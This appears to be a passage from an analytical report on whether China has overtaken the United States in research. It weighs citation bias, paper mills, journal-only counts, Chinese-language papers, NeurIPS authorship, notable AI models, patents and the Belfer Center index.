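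China's rapid growth also makes the simple measure of home bias too high. The 14.9% benchmark is an average over the whole period, but most citations to Chinese papers came in the later years, when China produced a much larger share of the world's papers. Qiu and colleagues accounted for this with a regression that controlled for field, period, distance and language. China's bias was then about 32 points, compared with two for the average country, so growth explains only part of the measured bias.

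It is harder to tell whether Chinese researchers cite each other too much or foreign researchers cite them too little. Both would raise the share of China's citations that come from home, but only the first would inflate its citation count. Suppose Chinese papers deserve 100 citations from home and 100 from abroad, but receive only 50 from abroad. The home share rises from 50% to 67%, and Qiu and colleagues' correction would then reduce China's total, which was already too low.

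They have some evidence that home citations are inflated. In countries with a strong home bias, citations from home are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They suggest that researchers in China may cite senior colleagues who influence grants and promotions, but they did not test this explanation.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy found a similar pattern in more recent papers. Chinese researchers made 62% of the citations to China's papers from 2020 to 2022 that ranked in the world's top 10% by citations, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese researchers more likely to cite each other compared with global peers* (2024). China wrote roughly 28% of the world's papers in 2022, by the National Science Board's count, so its share of these citations again exceeded its share of papers by about 34 percentage points.

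Wong Leung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may favor colleagues and compatriots when citing papers. They say this is one reason they chose Web of Science, which selects its journals strictly, and left out a Chinese citation database. But this choice does not remove the bias, which Qiu and colleagues found among citations from Web of Science papers.

Qiu and colleagues' correction would leave a Chinese paper with 58% of its citations on average and an American one with 84%. A typical Chinese paper would then need about 1.5 times as many citations as an American one to reach ASPI's top 10%. China would lose its narrow lead in quantum sensors and might lose its new leads in natural language processing and genetic engineering, but it would almost certainly keep its lead in batteries. The effect on machine learning, where China had 2.4 times as many top papers as the runner-up, is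 harder to judge because it depends on how many Chinese papers are only just inside the top 10%.

### Paper mills and retractions

Fraud could inflate China's position too. Paper mills sell fabricated papers, or authorship of papers, to researchers who need publications. Chinese universities long paid researchers cash for publishing papers, which gave them a reason to buy. ASPI removes retracted papers, but journals can retract only the fakes they find. A country's number of retractions therefore depends on both how many of its papers are fraudulent and how closely others check them.

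The filters that NCSES applies to Scopus removed 7% of China's papers and 1.5% of American ones. This comparison between the countries is rough because the filters exclude whole journals and conference series, so they remove genuine papers along with fake ones and miss any fakes in respectable journals.

Reducing ASPI's figures for 2019–2023 by the same percentages would put the United States ahead in only two of the 57 technologies that China leads, quantum sensors and gravitational-force sensors. China would keep its lead in all 13 materials technologies even if ASPI cut China's total by 21%, the filters' worldwide figure for materials science, and left other countries' totals unchanged.

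Paper mills could still have a larger effect through citations. A mill can have its fake papers cite its other customers' papers, which could lift weak papers into the top 10%. Deleting the fakes after ranking the papers would leave those weak papers in the top 10%.

### Research and industrial ability

ASPI's own examples provide the strongest case against reading its rankings as a measure of technological power. In advanced aircraft engines, China published 63% of the highly cited papers in 2019–2023 and had all ten leading institutions. Yet Gaida and colleagues cite reports of unreliable Chinese jet engines, and say that China depended entirely on American and Swedish companies for the steel used in the bearings. China passed the United States in highly cited papers on these engines in 2011, but the United States kept filing more patents each year until 2019.

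Wong Leung and colleagues conclude that China sometimes leads in research because it is behind in industry and is trying to catch up. Conversely, Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips but ranks seventh in research on them. It ranked second in 2008–2010, so part of its present strength may rest on older research.

The rankings match production much more closely in batteries. China produced about 75% of the highly cited papers in 2023 and 77% of the world's batteries in 2022. Research was not the only cause of its share of production, since the government also gave the electric vehicle industry a reported $29 billion in subsidies and tax breaks between 2009 and 2022.

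In AI and quantum computing, the most prominent companies in the rankings are American. IBM ranked first in the world in quantum computing in 2019–2023, and Google ranked fourth. Google was also first in natural language processing. Chinese companies rank much lower, even in their strongest technologies. Huawei was the top Chinese company in advanced radio communication but only 58th overall. China's highly cited research comes mostly from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so other organizations usually have to turn it into products. The academy does some of this itself and says its research had produced more than 2,000 companies by 2022.

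ASPI replies that the tracker measures research effort, which points to a country's future technology, not its present level. The Strategist repeats this in the 2026 edition. The distinction is reasonable, but ASPI does not always keep to it. Gaida and colleagues open their report by saying that Western democracies are "losing the global technological competition", a claim about much more than research.

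There is also little evidence that research leads predict industrial ones. Wong Leung and colleagues compared papers with patents in only two technologies, chips and aircraft engines. Batteries and solar panels fit the prediction, but ASPI chose them after China had already succeeded in both. The 2003–2007 rankings are old enough to test it, but the United States led in nearly every technology then, so there is little variation in who led to compare with later industrial results. China's many new leads will allow a better test in the 2030s.

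Wong Leung and colleagues think the United States may have moved some military research out of public view earlier than China did, which would make the American decline look steeper than it was.

### Who funds the tracker

The US State Department and SCSP, an American think tank, paid for the first edition. The Australian government partly funded the 2024 update. Australia's defense science agency helped with the first search terms. ASPI describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and it mainly aims to advise the Australian government on defense and strategy. It also sells access to the data. According to ASPI's *Research*, a page of answers for users, the fees fund the research, and only three of the 74 technologies are free to view.

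These funders and customers have an interest in evidence of a Chinese challenge, and ASPI uses its results to argue for more research spending by the United States and its allies. These interests could influence which technologies ASPI tracks and how it presents them, and the term "monopoly risk" is an obvious example. They cannot explain the overall trend, which also appears in counts by the National Science Board and Japan's science policy institute. Because of the connection between SCSP and ASPI, SCSP's reports and ASPI's tracker are not fully independent sources, although SCSP's conclusion on quantum computing is favorable to the United States.

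## What journal papers alone show

China overtook the United States in journal papers in all three fields. Counting only journal papers makes little difference to the comparison in quantum science and biotechnology. In AI, it puts China ahead in an earlier year and makes its lead look larger, because American researchers publish much more of their AI work at conferences or as preprints.

### Okamura's journal-only curves

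Okamura plotted the annual output of China and the United States twice, once for works of every kind and once for journal papers alone. In AI, quantum science and biotechnology, the curves for journal papers are lower but have roughly the same shape as those for all works. Okamura reports the same result for the other 12 disciplines and for the 30 most productive countries.

The drop is largest in AI and pure mathematics, where works other than journal papers make up about 40% of recent output, compared with just over 20% in biotechnology. If the 40% held for China, its 150,000 AI works from 2021 would include about 90,000 journal papers. The share also varies by country. American researchers, for example, publish an unusually high proportion of their marine and aerospace engineering outside journals.

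Okamura gives no separate crossing years for journal papers. They could differ from the years for all works even though the curves look alike, because a small change can reverse the order of two nearly level countries. The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of curves include the false peak in China's output around 2011, which Zheng and colleagues traced to journal articles.

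### How journals can change the leader

Suppose the United States produces 100 works in a year and China produces 90. If half of the American works and 65% of the Chinese ones are journal papers, China leads in journal papers by 58.5 to 50 but trails in total works.

Let *U* and *C* be the two countries' totals, and *u* and *c* the shares of those totals that are journal papers. China leads in journal papers when:

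*C* × *c* > *U* × *u*, or *C* / *U* > *u* / *c*

In the example, *u* / *c* is 0.5 / 0.65, or 0.77, so China needs only 77 works to match the journal output from 100 American works. If China's total were gaining on the American total by 10% a year, it would take almost three years to rise from 77% of that total to 100%. A count of journal papers would therefore show China catching up with the United States almost three years earlier than a count of all works would.

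Counting journal papers alone changes the comparison only if China and the United States publish different shares of their work in journals. If both published 60% of their work there, leaving out the rest would lower both curves by the same proportion and keep the ratio between them the same.

### Chinese and American journal shares in AI

In AI the difference is large. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives each country's share of the world's journal papers, conference papers and repository papers, which are mostly preprints. The data come from CSET, which merged six sources, including Web of Science, CNKI and arXiv. CSET used a classifier to find AI papers in English and a list of keywords to find those in Chinese. Multiplying the shares by the world totals gives these approximate numbers for 2021:

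| Type | World | China | United States | China per US paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 293,500 | 116,700 | 29,400 | 4.0 |
| Conference papers | 85,100 | 22,300 | 14,700 | 1.5 |
| Repository papers | 65,200 | 7,700 | 15,300 | 0.5 |
| **All three** | **443,800** | **146,700** | **59,400** | **2.5** |

Journal papers make up about 80% of the Chinese total and 50% of the American one. Someone who looked only at journals would conclude that China publishes four AI papers for every American one, when the ratio for all three types is two and a half to one. (Books, theses and other types, about a tenth of the world's AI publications, are missing from the table because Stanford HAI does not divide them by country.)

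According to the report's highlights, China leads in "total AI journal, conference, and repository publications". That is true of the three types combined, but the United States had twice as many repository papers as China.

Journals' 80% share of China's papers would be lower without papers in Chinese, most of which probably appeared in journals. Stanford HAI does not say how many there were. If they made up half of China's journal papers, journals would account for 66% of its remaining output, still well above the American 50%. China would then have twice as many journal papers as the United States instead of four times as many. By the formula above, China could lead in English-language journal papers even if it published only about three quarters as many English-language papers overall as the United States.

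The American lead in preprints is less certain than China's lead in journals, because 23% of preprints have no known country, compared with 7% of journal papers and 3% of conference papers. One reason is that arXiv, as Okamura notes, does not require authors to state an affiliation. But to match the American total, China's share of the unassigned preprints would have to be 50 percentage points larger than the American share. That would be surprising, because the United States has twice as many of the preprints whose country is known.

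Citations follow a similar pattern. In 2021, Chinese papers received 29% of the citations to AI journal papers and American papers received 15%. The United States led narrowly in citations to conference papers, by 24% to 22%, and more clearly in citations to repository papers, by 29% to 21%. Counting only journals therefore omits the two types of publication in which American AI research received more citations than Chinese research.

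### Crossing years for each type of AI paper

AI Index (2021), an earlier edition of the Stanford report, gives the order in which China overtook the United States. It used Microsoft Academic Graph for journal and conference papers, and arXiv for preprints. The table compares its dates with those in the 2023 edition.

| Type | 2021 edition | 2023 edition, with papers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers | 2017, after a brief lead in 2004 | By 2010 |
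| Conference papers | 2019 | Probably by 2017 |
| Preprints | Not by 2020 | Not by 2021 |

In both editions, China moved ahead of the United States first in journals, then at conferences, and was still behind in preprints when the data ended. In the 2021 edition, an analyst who used only journal papers would date China's lead two years earlier than one who used only conference papers.

The two dates for journals are much further apart than the dates for journals and conferences. Papers in Chinese probably account for most of the gap between the journal dates, because CSET included CNKI and searched for Chinese keywords. Language may also explain why Cady and Etzioni dated China's overall lead to 2006. They used the same database as the 2021 edition but counted every paper in simplified Chinese as China's.

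China did not pass the United States in citations to journal papers until 2020, three years after it took a lasting lead in the number of papers. That year China had 20.7% of these citations worldwide and the United States had 19.8%.

### How much AI research appears in journals

Okamura, citing a 2019 study by the information scientist Jinseok Kim, writes that computer scientists have published more often at conferences and on preprint servers than in journals. One reason is speed, since a result can take several years to appear in a journal, and by then others may have built on it or replaced it.

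Journals have a larger role in the latest figures for AI. Stanford HAI found about 124,000 AI papers from journals in 2024, roughly as many as from conferences (62,000) and repositories (62,500) combined. The number of conference papers rose from about 37,000 in 2013 to 62,000 in 2024, but their share of the total fell from 36.6% to 23.8%.

The text of the same report gives journals a share of 62.8%, but the 124,000 journal papers in its chart are 48% of its total of 258,000 AI papers. The 62.8% must be a mistake or a share of some smaller total, because with conferences at 23.8% it would leave only 13.4% for everything else, and repositories alone had about 24%.

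Other editions give very different shares, as the table of world totals shows.

| Edition | Year of papers | All AI papers | Journals | Conferences | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2021 | 496,000 | 59% | 17% | 13% |
| 2024 | 2022 | 242,000 | 96% | 17% | 2% |
| 2026 | 2024 | 258,000 | 48% | 24% | 24% |

The apparent move almost entirely into journals in 2022, and back out afterwards, comes from changes in how AI papers were counted, not from changes in where researchers published. By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), CSET had changed both its sources and its method of identifying AI papers. It also allowed one paper to have more than one type, so the shares for 2022 add up to well over 100%. The 2026 edition instead uses only computer science papers from OpenAlex.

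CSET's revision turned a decline in conference papers into a rise. In the 2023 edition, the number peaked in 2019 and had fallen by a fifth by 2021, to 85,094. In the 2024 edition, the 2021 figure was 31,629, and the number was rising by about a third a year.

The exact journal shares of 80% for China and 50% for the United States therefore deserve little confidence. The direction of the difference is more reliable, because the separate years that the 2021 edition gives for China overtaking the United States are consistent with it and come from different data.

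### Counting a preprint and its journal version

The best argument for counting only journal papers is that it avoids counting the same research twice. A team might post a paper on arXiv in December 2020, present it at a conference in 2021 and publish a longer version in a journal in 2022. A database can list these as three works or combine them into one, which could be recorded as a preprint from 2020 or a journal paper from 2022.

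Counting a preprint and its journal version as separate works favors whichever country posts more preprints. Suppose researchers in China and the United States each publish 100 journal papers, and that half of the American papers but only a quarter of the Chinese ones first appeared as preprints. A database that counted both versions would list 150 American works and 125 Chinese ones. Counting only journal papers would remove the duplicates and correctly show a tie.

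Stanford HAI's 2021 figures show how much counting repository papers twice could affect the comparison in AI. If every repository paper also appeared in a journal or at a conference, the true totals would be about 139,000 papers for China and 44,100 for the United States, a ratio of 3.2 to one. If none did, the ratio would be 2.5 to one. China's lead in journals alone is four to one, so repository duplicates cannot explain the whole difference between a journal-only count and a fuller one. Duplicates between conferences and journals could change the ratio further.

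Counting only journal papers also misses preprints that are never published elsewhere, which is partly why Okamura includes preprints. If developers describe an important AI method only on arXiv, the count omits it, however many researchers use it.

Combining versions of a paper makes the most recent years look less journal-based than they will later. Stanford HAI warns that some repository papers from 2024 may not have reached a journal or conference yet. Once they do, later editions could count them as journal or conference papers instead. A comparison of journal output in 2024 and 2020 would therefore set an incomplete year against a nearly complete one.

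Zhang and colleagues checked OpenAlex's records for Chinese journals by hand and found duplicates there too. Limiting a search to journals therefore leaves some double counts, but it makes the totals much more stable, since OpenAlex's 2025 rewrite barely changed its number of journal papers.

### Quantum science and biotechnology

Journal papers are a better guide in these two fields, though for different reasons. In quantum science, the most detailed comparison uses only journals. Parker and colleagues counted about two and a half times as many papers on quantum communication from China as from the United States. The two countries could have produced equal amounts of research on the subject, inside and outside journals, only if American researchers published a far smaller share of theirs in journals. If all of China's work appeared in journals, the American share would have to be 39%.

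In quantum computing, the United States led by only about 4% in journal papers, so a small difference in publishing habits could reverse the order. If 80% of American work and 76% of Chinese work appeared in journals, for example, China would lead slightly in the total. The field lies between physics and computer science, and its computer scientists may publish at conferences, as those in AI do. Unless we know how much of each country's work appears at conferences, we can't tell which country a fuller count would favor.

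According to Okamura, China and the United States both publish a low share of their biotechnology work outside journals. Only about a fifth of the world's biotechnology output appears outside journals, so the two countries' shares could differ somewhat without much effect on the comparison. If China published 85% of its biotechnology work in journals and the United States 75%, China would take the lead in journal papers when its total output reached 88% of the American total. If China were gaining on the United States by 10% a year, it would lead in journal papers a little more than a year before it led in all works.

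A difference of that size could matter under the widest definition of biotechnology, which includes all of biology and health, because the two countries were within about 1% of each other in 2022. It would not matter under the National Science Board's narrow definition, which gave China a lead of nearly five to one in 2023. The year China overtakes the United States therefore depends far more on how biotechnology is defined than on whether the count includes only journal papers or all works.

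### Choosing certain journals

Many comparisons cover only selected journals, so the choice of journals can determine which country ranks first. *A Bibliographic Study on Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) counts 4,639 Chinese articles and 3,124 American ones in a set of AI journals, which it divides into commercial and open-access.

| Journals | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 4,433 | 1,666 |
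| Open access | 206 | 1,458 |
| **Total** | **4,639** | **3,124** |

China leads by more than two and a half to one in the commercial journals, but the United States leads by seven to one in the open-access journals. The overall result therefore depends on how many journals of each kind are in the set. If the open-access group were a little more than twice as large, with the same mix of countries, the United States would have the higher total.

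The Nature Index is the strictest of the well-known journal counts. It covers research papers in a small group of natural and health science journals that scientists chose for their reputation, and its main measure divides the credit for each paper among its authors. In 2025 China's total was about twice that of the United States. China's lead was only slightly larger in the Board's much wider count for 2024, at 2.5 papers for every American one. Weak journals therefore cannot be the main source of China's lead in science as a whole.

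The index is a poor guide to AI because it includes few conference papers, so China's lead in the index mainly reflects other fields. It is a much better guide to quantum physics. In biology and health, the United States still leads in the index, and China does less well there than in a plain count of papers.

A count labeled "journal articles" may also include conference papers. In its notes on one such indicator, based on the American government's figures from Scopus, Our World in Data describes the articles as coming from "a selection of conference proceedings and peer-reviewed journals". The Board's totals contain the same mixture, so the indicator is not a separate check on what journals alone would show.

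### Journals in Chinese

Scopus leaves out many AI papers written in Chinese. In August 2019, Ish and colleagues searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 papers from China. The equivalent Chinese term returned 10,733 results in CNKI, about two and a half times as many.

Ish and colleagues took this only as a sign that the two literatures are similar in size. Their caution is reasonable, since they compared results for a single term and CNKI's results can include theses and conference papers.

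Using OpenAlex instead recovers only a small part of what is missing. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of journals that OpenAlex covers and the share of those journals' articles that it includes. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of its overall coverage, if the missing journals are about as large as the others.

| Field | Journals included | Articles included from those journals | Estimated overall coverage |
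|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% | 22% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% | 12% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% | 9% |

Chinese libraries classify computing under industrial technology, so a count of AI journal papers from OpenAlex may omit about nine in ten of the papers in Chinese journals in that category. OpenAlex's coverage of biology is better but still poor. These figures combine all years, and coverage of recent papers is even lower.

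Some journal papers are in OpenAlex but do not appear in a search by journal. Zhang and colleagues found 192,108 articles by DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, that they could not find by the journal's serial number. About 13% of them had no journal recorded. One was a 2009 paper on deformed limestone from the *Chinese Journal of Geophysics*. An analyst who searched OpenAlex only for journal papers could miss such articles.

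If papers in Chinese were counted, China's lead over the United States would be larger and would have begun earlier. By the 2023 figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, China would have about 2.4 times as many natural-science articles as it has in Web of Science's main science index. But the papers in Chinese and those in the index are not equally influential, so adding them together may overstate China's contribution as much as leaving out the papers in Chinese understates it.

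Xie and Freeman estimated that papers in Chinese receive about a fifth as many citations as the mostly English papers in Scopus, so they counted each one as a fifth of a Scopus paper. On that basis, China produced 36% of the world's scientific papers and received 37% of the citations. NBER's *Measuring the Explosive Growth in Chinese Research* (2018) puts China's share of Scopus papers alone at 18.6% in 2016, already above the American share.

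Part of the increase comes from the partial credit that Xie and Freeman gave China for papers by Chinese researchers abroad, which had already raised its share of Scopus papers to 23.3%. If papers in Chinese account for the rest of the rise to 36%, there must have been about as many of them as there were papers from the whole world in Scopus. The exchange rate then has a strong effect on the result:

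| Value of a paper in Chinese | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| One tenth of a Scopus paper | 30% |
| One fifth | 36% |
| One half | 49% |
| The same as a Scopus paper | 61% |

There are good reasons to give CNKI papers a low value. Chinese universities require many graduate students to publish a paper from their thesis before they can receive a degree, which produces narrow papers that in other countries might stay in a university library. Universities also reward publication in English, so researchers tend to send their best work to journals abroad. Of the CNKI papers from 2013, 45% received no citations in the next three years, compared with 29% of Scopus papers.

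Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, because they depend on how many researchers can read it as well as on how good it is. A useful study of a Chinese hospital's patients may get few citations because few doctors outside China will see it. A count from Web of Science in effect gives such papers no weight, which is harder to defend than giving them a fifth of the weight of other papers. Any positive weight moves the year when China overtakes the United States earlier, in AI possibly by a decade or more.

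## AI conferences, released models and other measures outside journals

China passed the United States in total AI conference papers around 2019. By 2025, researchers working in China also outnumbered those working in the United States at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The United States still releases more notable AI models and owns more influential patents, and an index from Harvard's Belfer Center ranks it first in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

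### Why a few conferences matter so much

The most-cited paper of this century, by *Nature*'s count, is an AI paper that He Kaiming and colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. It introduced ResNet, a way to train much deeper neural networks. Its central idea is now part of almost every generative AI model, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Counts by address credit the paper to China, while counts by company headquarters credit it to the United States. Such cases are common at Microsoft, which has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers since 2018, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

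CVPR and the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR select papers much as journals do, but with a submission deadline. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the organizers reject most of them within a few months. NeurIPS accepted about 20% of submissions in 2019. Because the review is strict and fast, AI researchers often send their best work to these conferences, and employers and universities treat an accepted paper as a mark of quality.

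The website CSRankings ranks computer science departments using only papers from leading conferences, including 13 in AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used the same 13 conferences to represent the whole field of AI, citing earlier evidence that top conferences are as influential as good journals. Other researchers combine conference and journal papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers, half of them from conferences.

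Databases record machine learning conference papers poorly. Li and colleagues found 23,135 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2000 and mid-2024. But *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists yearly figures that add up to about 20,100 papers for NeurIPS and ICLR alone from 2014 to 2023. That would leave only about 3,000 for ICML and for the other years of NeurIPS and ICLR. Li and colleagues probably missed many papers because they searched by DOI, which machine learning conferences often do not assign.

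The conferences also grew between 2014 and 2024, NeurIPS from 412 papers to 4,036 and ICLR from 69 to 2,261. NeurIPS therefore has many more authors today than it did ten years ago.

### Where NeurIPS authors work

The best evidence on countries at NeurIPS comes from tracking people rather than papers. MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, traced the careers of NeurIPS authors at several conferences. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 for Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to their study, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The study covers 10,280 of those authors, or about 40%.

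| Conference | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Almost 60% | – |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The 2019 figure comes from MIT Technology Review (2024) and the others from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

If each country's share changed at a steady rate between 2022 and 2025, China first led at the 2025 conference. However, the American share in 2022 is uncertain. MIT Technology Review, reporting MacroPolo's own results, put it at only two fifths. With that lower figure, the two countries would have been level at the 2024 conference, and the American decline since 2022 would be half as large.

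The number of American researchers taking part in NeurIPS may have risen even as their share fell, because the conference published more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% over those three years, and the number working in China more than tripled.

The new sample of 10,280 people is far larger than the old ones. MacroPolo's 2019 sample had 675 people, so chance alone could have moved a national share by three or four percentage points. In the new sample, chance matters much less than who was included. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI tools and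 had people check the results.

If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more fully, the sample will contain too many of them. China leads by 6.4 points among the 40% of authors in the study. For the United States to lead among all authors, it would have to be ahead by more than 4.3 points among the other 60%:

0.40 × 6.4 = 0.60 × 4.3

That would be a reversal of more than ten points between the two groups, which is unlikely but possible because OpenReview profiles are not a random sample.

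Counting authors also favors countries with large teams. If 60 American papers had four authors each and 50 Chinese papers had six each, with nobody writing more than one paper, China would lead by 300 authors to 240 despite producing fewer papers. The Carnegie figures therefore do not prove that China now produces more NeurIPS papers.

### Training and retention

The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. By this measure, 57% of the 2025 authors came from China, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% came from the United States. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69%.

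Multiplying the share trained in China by the share who stayed shows how much each change contributed.

| | Trained in China | Stayed in China | Trained and working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% |
| 2025, at the 2022 rate of staying | 57% | 57% | 32% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% |

About half of the gain came from a larger share of the authors coming from China, and half from more of those authors staying there. If more had not stayed, China would probably still have been behind the United States, where many of them would have gone. Almost all the authors who work in China also studied there, whereas about two thirds of those who work in the United States took their first degree abroad.

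Carnegie reports a net American gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025" and a net Chinese loss of 1,729. These figures closely match the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who earned their first degree there, so they cover moves made over whole careers rather than in that year alone.

Few of the Chinese researchers already in the United States seem to have left. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, Carnegie researchers found in a 2025 follow-up that 87 were still at American institutions. The change comes mainly from younger researchers who never moved to the United States. Ma and Yang suggest that the causes are a strong job market in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, but do not separate their effects. Stanford HAI finds a similar slowdown in a wider group, with 89% fewer AI researchers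 and developers moving to the United States than in 2017.

*The Economist* analysed NeurIPS and found that 51% of the 2025 authors started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, 凤凰网 reports. Its results show the same trend as Carnegie's, but its figure is six points below Carnegie's 57%, a gap nearly as large as China's lead in the share of authors who work there.

Estimates of the whole AI workforce disagree far more. Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, while Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country. The two count different groups, because Stanford HAI looks at leading people and includes inventors as well as authors. NeurIPS authors are a selected but no longer small group, so they fall somewhere between the two.

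Stricter selection criteria used to favor the United States. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers, wherever they worked, did only about 9% of the most elite research at the 2018 conference.

### ICML, ICLR and CVPR

There is much less evidence on how countries compare at the other conferences. *CS-PaperSum* (2025), a dataset of papers from 31 computer science conferences, describes American institutions as the largest contributors. This observation combines several years and focuses on the most productive institutions, so it could be true even if China had already moved ahead in the latest year.

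*Position* (2025), a paper on the strains that growth puts on AI conferences, gives attendance at ICLR by country.

| ICLR | Place | From the US | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rwanda | 1,960 | 1,222 |
| 2024 | Austria | 1,647 | 814 |
| 2025 | Singapore | 2,172 | 1,946 |

The United States had more attendees at ICLR than China every year, but attendance is a poor measure of authorship. One author of a paper may travel while five stay at home, and people without a paper can attend too. Visas and distance also affect who attends. China came closest in 2025, when the conference was in Singapore, a much shorter flight from China than from the United States. The attendance figures cannot show whether or when China overtook the United States in ICLR papers, and they are weak evidence about authorship at ICML or CVPR.

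### Notable models

The AI Index takes its count of notable models from Epoch AI, an American research institute. For 2025, the printed edition listed 50 American and 30 Chinese models. The later web version lists 59 and 35 because Epoch kept adding models from that year, but the ratio of American to Chinese models stayed at about 1.7 to one.

Epoch includes a model if it passes at least one of several tests, such as improving on the best result on a recognized benchmark, collecting more than 1,000 citations or attracting a very large number of users. A new model has had no time to collect citations, so its inclusion depends heavily on benchmarks, use and the judgment of Epoch's staff. The staff may also notice American models sooner than Chinese ones that only have users in China. Each model counts once, whether it is the best in the world or a useful specialist tool, so the list is no better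 than a paper count at measuring the size of an advance.

Companies produced over 90% of the notable models in 2025. Universities write most AI papers, so counts of models and counts of papers cover largely different organizations. The list of notable models also captures research that may never be published as a paper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside a model), dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems.

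Assigning an AI model to one country is as complicated as assigning a paper. OpenAI's GPT-5 counts as wholly American, but *The Economist* found that 15% of the people credited on it had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to the news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

The United States also leads in the popularity of its free AI software. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, hosts about 5.6 million AI projects, and those based in the United States have received the most stars, which users give as a form of bookmark. Stars measure popularity among programmers, including students and hobbyists, and many of the projects are not research.

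### What company secrecy does to the counts

Secrecy has very little effect on total numbers of papers. If American companies had published a paper on each of the 59 notable models of 2025, they would have added 59 papers to an annual American total of at least 18,800 AI papers, compared with at least 45,800 for China. American companies would have to be withholding about 27,000 papers a year to close the gap, which is more than the whole country publishes.

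Lists of the most-cited papers are much more sensitive to missing papers. If China leads by five in a top 100, adding six missing American papers could reverse the order.

Secrecy at American companies could also explain part of China's lead at NeurIPS. China leads by about 1,600 people among the 25,677 authors, and large American companies employ enough researchers to close that gap if more were free to publish. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022 and Peking University ranked first in 2025. That change could have happened because Google published less or because Peking University grew faster.

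Chinese companies also keep some of their work secret, but DeepSeek, one of the best known, has publicly described its main models. The Hoover Institution counts 356 authors on the company's seven foundational papers, the latest from April 2026. More than half of these researchers have never had an affiliation outside China. The papers document some of the country's most influential AI work, yet they add only seven to its publication counts over several years. DeepSeek may be unusually open, so its example does not show how much other Chinese companies withhold.

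### Patents

China received about 70% of the world's AI patent grants in 2023, according to the 2025 AI Index. The 2026 edition still ranks China first in grants but reports that later patents cite American ones more often.

Patent counts and citations are both biased measures, as they are for papers. Governments can encourage researchers to patent small improvements, which raises the number of patents granted without adding much new technology. Citations favor older patents, and China's are newer on average because its share of patents granted rose sharply after 2010. Patent examiners add many of the citations and probably find documents in their own language most easily. A fair comparison would use patents from the same year and count citations from abroad separately.

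Patent counts also depend on whether an analyst credits a patent to the inventor's country or to the country where the application is filed. If an American company patents a chip in China, the first method counts the patent as American and the second counts it as Chinese. The Belfer Center uses the second method for semiconductor patents.

Patents cover only some of the research that companies don't publish in papers. A company has to describe a method to patent it, so one that wants to keep the method secret will avoid both patents and papers. Much of the practical knowledge needed to train a large model is also hard to patent.

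### The Belfer Center index

The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* compares 25 countries in five technologies and ranks the United States first in all of them. Its lead over China is large in AI and narrow in biotechnology. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), who compiled the index, score each country on eight to ten "pillars" for each technology. They convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1:

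score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each pillar's score by its weight, add the results and convert the total to a 100-point scale. Only one of the AI pillars is based entirely on papers.

| AI pillar | Weight | Main measure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding | United States |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications | China |
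| Algorithms | 15% | Notable models | United States |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers | United States |
| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband | China |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Results in benchmark tests | United States |
| International role and regulation | 5% | Agreements joined, laws passed | – |

The United States leads in pillars worth 60% of the score and China in pillars worth 35%. If the trailing country's score is the same fraction of the leader's in every pillar, China would draw level if the weight of publications rose from 20% to about 36% and the other weights fell in proportion.

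The size of each lead also matters. Among papers whose country is known, the AI Index attributes 29.2% to China and 12.0% to the United States. The American score for publications would therefore be about 0.41 of China's, and China would gain 12 points out of 100. The Belfer Center used the AI Index's 2023 counts of notable models, 61 for the United States and 15 for China, which give the United States an advantage of about 11 points and would nearly cancel China's gain. Funding, computing power and model accuracy then outweigh China's lead in data.

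The same calculation with the 2025 models, 59 American and 35 Chinese, reduces the American lead from 11 points to six. The index came out in June 2025 but uses data mostly from 2023, so it probably overstates the current American lead in this pillar.

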